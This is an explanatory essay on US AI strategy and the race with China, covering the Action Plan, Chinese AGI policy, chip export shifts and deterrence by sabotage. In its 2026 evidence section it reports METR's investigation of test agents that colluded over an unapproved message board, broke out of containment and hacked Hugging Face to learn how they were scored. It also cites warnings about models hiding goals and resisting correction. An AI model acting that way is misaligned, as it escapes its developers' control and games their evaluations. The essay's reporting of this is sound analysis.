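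The same two philosophers wrote about the subject again in October 2026, with Matthew Rendall. The "triple risk" in their title is that the United States might lose the race, that the race might start a war, and that people might lose control of AI. The first two risks are familiar from earlier arms races. A race might lead governments to automate military decisions, perhaps including nuclear ones. AI is also harder to count than missiles, so both sides could enter a war expecting to win.

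Rendall and colleagues, discussing loss of control, quote a comparison with the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". Officials who felt that way about AI might accept a double-digit chance of losing control rather than fall behind China. In the 2013 model, such officials would have an enmity close to 1.

The paper also proposes that the United States share solutions to the alignment problem with its rivals. During the Cold War, the American government shared information with the Soviet Union about devices that prevent the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons, because a Soviet accident would have endangered Americans too. The United States could share alignment solutions for the same reason, and it could keep racing and lose little of its lead.

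### A disagreement about what is coming

Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, sorted experts by what they expect from AI. Believers in "dominance" expect the first country with superintelligence to gain overwhelming power over the rest. Believers in "extinction" largely agree about how fast AI will progress and how powerful it will become, but expect people to lose control of it. The two camps differ mainly over whether developers will solve the alignment problem in time. Believers in "replacement" expect AI to take over much of people's work without overturning the economy or the balance of power.

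The Trump administration is hard to classify. It talks about dominance, but when David Sacks dismissed a rapid takeoff in 2025, his expectations were closer to replacement. Someone who holds that view thinks the loss-of-control objection concerns a machine that nobody will build for a long time, so a better argument about control won't persuade them without evidence about the speed of progress.

Many experts don't fit into one camp, because a person can want the United States to win and still think the race is very dangerous. Amadori and colleagues quote Anthropic's Dario Amodei both hoping that democracies can turn an AI lead into a "durable advantage" and putting the chance of something going catastrophically wrong at 10% to 25%.

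### Reactions to the Action Plan

Safety groups were already divided when the administration asked for comments in early 2025. Writing for the Future of Life Institute, Van Beek (2025) asked in *Recommendations for the U.S. AI Action Plan* for a mandatory off-switch for all advanced AI and a moratorium on systems that might escape human control. He presented these as ways to keep the presidency from losing power to a machine, perhaps the framing most likely to appeal to Trump.

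The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), known for its warnings about human extinction, repeated them in its *Response to RFI on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*, but also discussed the need to maintain American technological leadership, alongside coordination with China. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund went further and accepted the race, writing in *CAIS AF Submits Recommendations in Response to Administration's AI Action Plan RFI* of the need to "stay ahead in the race to build a world-changing technology".

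When the plan came out in July, most of these advocates were relieved. *Trump's surprisingly OK AI Action Plan*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, collected reactions. Michael Kleinman of the Future of Life Institute called parts of the plan a "step in the right direction", but said the plan missed an opportunity to discuss loss of control and was "at best a start".

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed the administration's AI Action Plan line by line in *America's AI Action Plan Is Pretty Good*. He praised its proposals on testing frontier models, screening synthetic DNA and enforcing chip controls, though he thought many of them were too weak. He disliked its "Full Racing Mindset". He objected that officials treated a golden age as the certain result of winning, whereas he thought the most likely winners of the AI race were the AIs. He also found it odd that officials wanted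 international bodies to promote innovation, since countries agree on common standards partly to avoid a race to the bottom.

Even so, Mowshowitz saw little conflict between safety and speed for now, because nobody can deploy a system they can't rely on. If he is right, the 2013 model overstates how much the first precautions slow development, and a government that wanted only to win should still spend far more on safety. He expected the two to conflict eventually.

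Harlan Stewart of MIRI was less satisfied. According to Mowshowitz, Stewart said the plan contained some good things but didn't take seriously what Sacks himself had called a "potential successor species". He contrasted the plan with the Manhattan Project and the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. *Trump's New AI Plan Is Necessary but Insufficient*, a more sympathetic commentary from AEI, approved of the focus on competitiveness but shared the worry about machines that could outthink their creators.

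Anthropic was the most comfortable with the goal of winning. Its *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* welcomed the plan's support for new data centers and safety research, and asked for a national rule requiring developers to report publicly on their safety tests. It also criticized the administration for allowing Nvidia to sell its H20 chip to China, which it said would "squander an opportunity to extend American AI dominance". Anthropic warns of catastrophe, yet on chips it was asking the government to race harder. These positions are consistent if a lead allows more time for safety, as Aschenbrenner argued. They make less sense to someone like Aguirre, who thinks no country should build these systems until people know how to control them.

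### The evidence of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, investigated the break-in in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026). About 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated through an unapproved message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to do so mainly to find out how the test was scoring them.

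METR's *Response to OSTP on AI Action Plan* (2025) had given the administration a broadly similar warning 16 months earlier, advising it to plan for AI systems that end up with unintended goals, hide them, and resist attempts to remove them. The break-in is strong evidence that agents can coordinate against their developer's rules and get past barriers meant to contain them. It's weaker evidence about superintelligence, since the agents were seeking information about a test, not power. It also doesn't show that racing was to blame, because a company with no competitors could have made the same mistakes.

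In October, METR published its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, the risk of its models causing a catastrophe through misalignment was low. METR's best guess was that this was correct, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that its own methods would detect a higher risk.

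This may be the more important finding for the race, because if limited capability is what keeps the risk low, the protection weakens as models improve, and the purpose of the race is to improve them quickly. Safety methods could improve just as fast, but METR's review gives little reason to assume they will.

### The call to slow down

In July 2026, before Amodei spoke up in September, the AI Futures Project proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The nonprofit had predicted dire outcomes from AI the year before. One country could hardly bring about such a delay alone. Even under an international agreement, Rendall and colleagues expect better algorithms to eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware, so a delay would gain time but not remove the danger.

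Amodei's call for a slowdown was less specific, but it came from someone building the technology, and his competitors Altman and Musk backed it. Vance's warning about incumbents applies, since a slowdown could protect the companies already in front. But it would also delay the three men's own products, and they have reason to know how well their safety measures work. Their agreement fits the 2013 model, in which a team may want everyone to be more careful but risk losing the race if it is more careful alone. Competitors who agree to slow down may break antitrust law, so they would probably need the government's help.

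Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" on September 14, the Associated Press reported, and he and his allies argued that the United States had to stay ahead of China. The Future of Life Institute had already objected to leaving safety to the companies. Its president, Aguirre, welcomed a June order that set up an AI working group, but said in *FLI President on the White House Executive Order* (2026) that "voluntary frameworks are not enough".

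METR's review partly supports Trump's view of how large the danger is, since METR also judged the present risk from Anthropic's models to be low. But METR's main reason was that the models were still limited, and that doesn't justify improving them faster.

Whether a pause would hand China the lead depends on how long the pause lasts and how far behind China is. If China is years behind, as Bessent thought in November, American companies could wait several months for test results and still be ahead. If China is close, American companies might well lose the lead if they alone paused for a long time, though the 2013 model also predicts the most reckless behavior in a close race.

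An official could reply that a lead of even a few months might be decisive once AI systems start improving themselves, because it would then grow quickly. That is a serious argument against pausing, but it relies on the rapid takeoff that Sacks dismissed in 2025. Such a takeoff would also leave the winner very little time to check whether its systems were still under control.

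## How foreign-policy analysts judge the race with China

The administration's case depends on the assumption that China would keep racing whatever the United States did. China specialists disagree about whether it would, and even about what the Chinese government is trying to achieve.

### China's aims

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, titled a May 2025 paper on the supposed race *The Most Dangerous Fiction*. He and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, explained their doubts about the race in The Wire China. They wrote that most of the Chinese government's influential advisers doubt that AGI is imminent and think today's methods are probably inadequate for building it. They added that China's leaders haven't made AGI a national target and mainly want AI to help the economy move beyond low-cost exports, and that there is no sign of a Chinese Manhattan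 Project. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke do see a race to AGI, but they wrote that "it is being run between U.S. companies".

Ó hÉigeartaigh also helped research Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which traces how technology companies used the story of a race to argue for lighter regulation and military partnerships, among other things. The story could still be true even though it suits the companies, so the Chinese evidence matters more.

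Part of the dispute is about translation. In spring 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's senior leadership, called for developing *tongyong rengong zhineng*. The phrase can mean AGI in the American sense or "general-purpose AI", such as a chatbot that handles many kinds of task. ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*, an early 2025 debate between an invented believer and an invented skeptic, points out that the party's newspaper explained the phrase in the second sense a couple of months later. The industry ministry funded projects under the same heading that aimed for data centers with just 1,024 AI chips, while American companies were building clusters of 100,000. The ministry also listed AGI alongside the metaverse.

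ChinaTalk judged that the skeptic had won the argument, especially on the government's intentions. Company founders were more ambitious than the government. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek, whose cheap and capable models startled American investors in early 2025, had said, "Our destination is AGI."

The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* argues the opposite. A 2017 government plan already listed theories of "general" AI among its research aims. In 2020 the city of Beijing and the science ministry backed a new institute for AGI. In April 2025 President Xi Jinping told the Politburo to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage" in AI. That August the government issued its "AI+" plan for putting AI to use throughout the economy, with milestones in 2027, 2030 and 2035. Researchers at CSET, a Georgetown University center, likewise concluded that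 China's government shares DeepSeek's goal and is racing the United States to reach it.

Jamestown is right that a government can push for better models and wider use at the same time, so China's talk of using AI in factories and hospitals doesn't prove that it is indifferent to AGI. But Jamestown's argument relies on reading AGI into documents that are mostly about other things. The passages it quotes from the AI+ plan concern scientific models, software agents and new kinds of company, and Jamestown itself calls these capabilities "AGI-adjacent".

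The best single piece of evidence is China's 15th Five-Year Plan, published in March 2026, which guides policy until 2030. One sentence tells officials to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", as translated in *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*. Trivium China's *What China’s 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance* calls this the first explicit reference to AGI in a major national policy document. That counts against the view that AGI was already official policy, and "explore" is a cautious verb. According to *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan*, much of the rest repeats the AI+ plan almost word for word.

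But China is certainly competing. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics counted 52 mentions of AI in China's new plan, up from six in the previous one. He found striking similarities to Trump's Action Plan, including calls to "accelerate" almost everything and a promise to "win the strategic initiative". The biggest difference he saw was that Chinese officials want the state in charge, while American officials want it out of the way. A commentary in Caixin Global (2026) nevertheless found the tone on AI "remarkably subdued" for a country whose developers had made seven of the 28 highest-scoring language models that month.

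By the fall of 2026 the skeptics had become less certain. Thompson (2026) interviewed a dozen specialists for *How China Thinks About AI* and cited a leaked transcript of a May investor meeting that confirmed Liang's devotion to AGI. Chorzempa told him that Chinese companies take AGI, and AI that improves itself, more seriously than most people believe. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment still thought China's leaders saw AI mainly as a way to improve a huge number of industries. VandeHei (2026), in *Inside China's mind on AI*, similarly described officials as focused on domestic uses they could monitor and steer.

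Then, in mid-November, the Communist Party's theory journal *Qiushi* warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals of its own and threaten human survival. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), Sheehan called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative outlet. The article did not call for slowing down and may not reflect a change in policy, but it shows that the idea of AI as a decisive and dangerous technology has reached the party's own press.

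The United States and China are in the same race if winning means market share or a general economic and military lead. If it means being first to superintelligence, the public evidence shows that some Chinese companies have that ambition, but it doesn't show that their government is committed to it. American officials can't be sure that China would refuse to slow down, and a highly public American push for superintelligence could persuade China's leaders to start their own.

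### How long a lead lasts

Leaving aside whether the race is real, Abiri (2025) asks in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* whether a country that wanted to win should give up safety rules to go faster, a trade he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice". He says it makes sense only if three things are true: the extra speed produces a lasting lead, the rules would have slowed companies down substantially, and the lead helps national security more than the loss of the rules harms it.

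Abiri, a law professor, rejects all three. He says the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine percent to two percent in 13 months, so a country would give up lasting protection for a brief advantage. He argues that clear rules can help companies by reducing uncertainty, as environmental standards pushed carmakers toward electric vehicles. And because AI spreads like other software, he says, when a country drops its safeguards, its enemies soon have the same unguarded capabilities.

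His third argument is the most persuasive, since a model that helps people make biological weapons also threatens the country that built it. The strength of the second depends on the rule. A reporting requirement may take a developer almost no time, but a month of compulsory testing can delay a release by a month. The first rests on figures from the start of 2025, and a gap in percentage points is hard to interpret because two models released six months apart can score almost the same on a test.

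Measuring the lead in time is more useful. In early 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. Brookings also found that American models kept a clear lead in mathematics, coding and long tasks carried out as agents. Bessent's "many years" may be right for chips, but it seems too long for models, given Epoch's estimate.

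Even a seven-month lag makes a large difference in cost. Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year, or about 3.6-fold in six months. Suppose an American company's new model completes a set of tasks for $100. A Chinese company that reached the same score six months later would pay about $28, and one that did so after a year would pay less than $8.

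The follower is not necessarily catching up, because the American company's costs have fallen too, and it has had the same six months to build something better. If both companies improve at the same rate, the follower stays six months behind, however little it pays. The estimate also covers only the cost of matching an old score, not the leader's cost of setting a new one.

The value of a short lead depends on the capability. Some capabilities matter once they pass a threshold, so a rival that gets there six months later, and for less money, has lost little. Others, such as finding software flaws, matter only relative to what the other side has, so even a six-month lead could be valuable.

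Analysts who expect the American lead to last point to computing power. David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, compared 2026 production equivalent to roughly 6.89 million of Nvidia's powerful B300 chips with 62,000 to 160,000 from Huawei, a difference of at least 43 times. Leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have publicly said that a shortage of advanced chips is their main constraint. Higher American spending adds to the advantage. Brookings put Alibaba's planned AI investment at over $53 billion in three years, while four American companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone.

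Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) notes that the controls did not stop DeepSeek from releasing a strong model far more cheaply than its American competitors, largely by using memory better and training on artificially generated data. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) goes further, arguing that export controls cannot stop frontier AI from spreading. But the controls can slow a rival without stopping it. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an account of China's main AI conference, describes China's shortage of compute and the ways around it as equally real, which fits a gap of several months between American and Chinese AI that neither closes nor grows very large.

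The political scientist Jeffrey Ding thinks the attention to the best model is misplaced. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argued that countries rise by spreading a general-purpose technology throughout their economy, and that inventing it first matters much less. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led in chemicals, but the United States pulled ahead because it trained large numbers of ordinary mechanical engineers, who brought new machinery into one industry after another. A century later, Japan took over much of the electronics industry, but the United States still benefited more from computers.

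Chinese organizations have often been slow to adopt software, so Ding's argument may not favor China even though its AI+ plan is about adoption. In DigiChina's forum, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China cited a cloud-computing utilization rate of about 28% in China, compared with roughly 60% in the United States. Ben Murphy, a translator of Chinese policy documents at CSET, described a persistent gap between state-funded researchers who make discoveries and the companies that could use those discoveries.

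A lead in adoption would probably last longer than a lead in models, because a rival that copied a model would still have to train a million workers and reorganize its hospitals around the new tools. The main objection to Ding is that his examples took decades. If AI systems begin doing most AI research, the leading country could gain a great deal before its factories and hospitals had adopted AI.

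### The threat of sabotage

If one country could pull decisively ahead in AI, its rival might stop it from doing so. This is the central claim of *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025) by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI.

The paper "Superintelligence Strategy," by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that if superintelligence would let one country dominate the others, the others cannot safely wait to see whether it succeeds. They would start by spying on the project. If it looked dangerous, they could secretly corrupt its training runs, then openly attack its power supply or computers, and as a last resort bomb its data centers. Since each side can do this to the other, neither can expect a bid for dominance to succeed. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI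 Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. It recommends that governments make the arrangement more stable by agreeing on which actions would provoke which responses and by building large data centers away from cities.

A commentary published by Australia's Lowy Institute rejects the nuclear comparison. Nuclear deterrence works because a country that strikes first still gets destroyed. With AGI, the commentary argues, the first country to succeed might never face retaliation, so each side has a reason to launch an unfinished system before the other does. It calls this the "suicide region", where both governments know the technology is unsafe, but each fears the other's success more.

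The disagreement is over whether sabotage could work in time. If it could, rushing would gain a country nothing, because its rival would wreck the project before it was finished. But the rival would need to know how close the project was to completion. Satellites can photograph a data center but can't detect a better algorithm. A developer might also spread its work over many sites or keep a backup of its model that would survive an attack. A government that doubted its ability to sabotage a rival would be back in the situation the Lowy commentary describes.

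Paul Triolo of the Asia Society Policy Institute worries that the United States and China could go to war by mistake. In The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, he writes that nobody will know exactly when a company is near AGI, and that what each government believes about the other may matter more than the truth. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. If Chinese leaders thought American companies were about to reach AGI with those chips, they might take action against the island that they would not otherwise consider.

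All of these scenarios require leaders who believe that superintelligence would be decisive, and many analysts don't. Alvin Graylin questions the assumptions behind the idea in Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*. Sheehan told Thompson that specialists in nuclear security find it very hard to accept that an AI system could neutralize a country's nuclear forces. If Chinese leaders agree with these specialists, they have little reason to bomb anything. The danger of sabotage would grow if they came to believe, as some American officials already say, that whoever loses this race loses everything.

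### Selling chips to China

If compute is America's main advantage, the administration's decisions about chips are the clearest test of whether its policies help it win the AI race. The administration has changed direction on chips several times.

The Biden administration restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in 2022, and Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20, to stay within the limits. The Trump administration halted H20 sales in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later, according to Becher in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. The H20 is less suited to training new models but runs them well, an ability that became more valuable as companies began building models that reason at length before answering.

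In December 2025 Trump agreed to sales of the much more powerful H200. From January 2026 officials reviewed applications individually, subject to security conditions. The chips passed through the United States on their way to China so that the government could collect a 25% tariff (Technopolis News, *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*, 2026).

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had lobbied for the sales for months. He said giving up the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country". The strategic version of his argument, the market-share case for exporting chips, is that sales keep China dependent on an American supplier and deprive Huawei of customers.

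Critics such as Feith answer that the sales give China advanced chips, the one thing it can't make enough of. His figures also weaken the claim about Huawei. Huawei can produce so few chips that it probably sells nearly all of them anyway, so an H200 would add to China's total compute without replacing a Huawei sale. Chinese officials are also unlikely to accept lasting dependence. MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) reports that they have promised "extraordinary measures" to support their technological ambitions, and the Five-Year Plan has a full section on self-reliance. A Chinese company can buy American chips for now and switch when domestic ones improve.

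Triolo thinks the controls themselves are the mistake. He estimates that the disruption has cost the chip industry hundreds of billions of dollars, and by May 2025 China had retaliated by banning exports of critical minerals and rare earths. Schaefer adds that the chip shortage has pushed Chinese planners to pool their computers and waste less capacity, which will help them whatever happens to the controls. These are real drawbacks, but they don't show that China would have been further behind with more chips.

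The policy changed again on November 16, 2026, when the Commerce Department issued a rule on overseas data centers. The rule closed a gap, described in TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole*, that had let Chinese companies rent time abroad on processors they couldn't legally buy.

The next day Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company had stopped shipping the licensed chips to China. It had sold $2.4 billion worth of them in the quarter that ended on October 25, according to the Reuters report in Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) confirmed that the company had left these sales out of its forecast.

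Huang had resigned the week before, and Kress was standing in for him. Huang returned on November 23, as NPR reported in *Trump claims credit as Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia* (2026), and may try to revive the sales. As of early December, the January licensing policy appears to remain in place, so Nvidia stopped shipping chips that Washington was still willing to approve. Some chips also reach China illegally. According to PBS News, Huang told senators on December 3 that he now believed smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips to China.

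Either a consistent ban or consistent sales would have had a clearer purpose than the administration's shifting policy. Chinese companies got billions of dollars' worth of good chips, which reduced the American lead. They also learned that Washington could cut off the supply at any time, which gave them a strong reason to replace American chips.

### Allies, immigration and research

Researchers at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, annotated the Action Plan in CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2025) when it came out, and they liked much of it. Janet Egan contrasted its promotion of American technology abroad with Biden's focus on restricting chips, which had angered allies. But she thought the United States would need sustained diplomacy to rebuild its reputation as a reliable partner.

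Vivek Chilukuri saw a tension between announcing a quest for "dominance" and asking other countries to build on American technology. Foreign governments already worried about depending on American cloud companies, and they had watched Washington use its economic power against them in trade disputes. He expected partnerships that respected their sovereignty to work better. Allies also matter for export controls, since Japan and the Netherlands make machines that China needs for its own chip factories. Triolo says the Biden administration pushed both countries into its controls against their will, and a threat of tariffs is unlikely to make them more willing.

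Chilukuri also pointed out that the government had no permanent way to compare America's position in emerging technologies with its rivals'. The intelligence agencies study foreign countries and the Commerce Department studies the United States, but they rarely combine their work.

Another CNAS researcher, Sam Howell, approved of the plan's emphasis on teaching Americans to use AI, but wrote that the country also "needs more engineers, technicians, and data scientists". Many such engineers come from abroad. In September 2025 Trump imposed a $100,000 payment on many new H-1B visas, which American employers use to hire skilled foreigners. A large AI company can pay that for a star researcher, but a startup or a university may not be able to.

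Chilukuri welcomed the plan's support for a national program that gives academics and startups access to computing power they could not otherwise afford. The National Science Foundation leads that program. Trump's budget proposal for 2026 would have cut the foundation's funding by more than half, but Congress kept most of the money.
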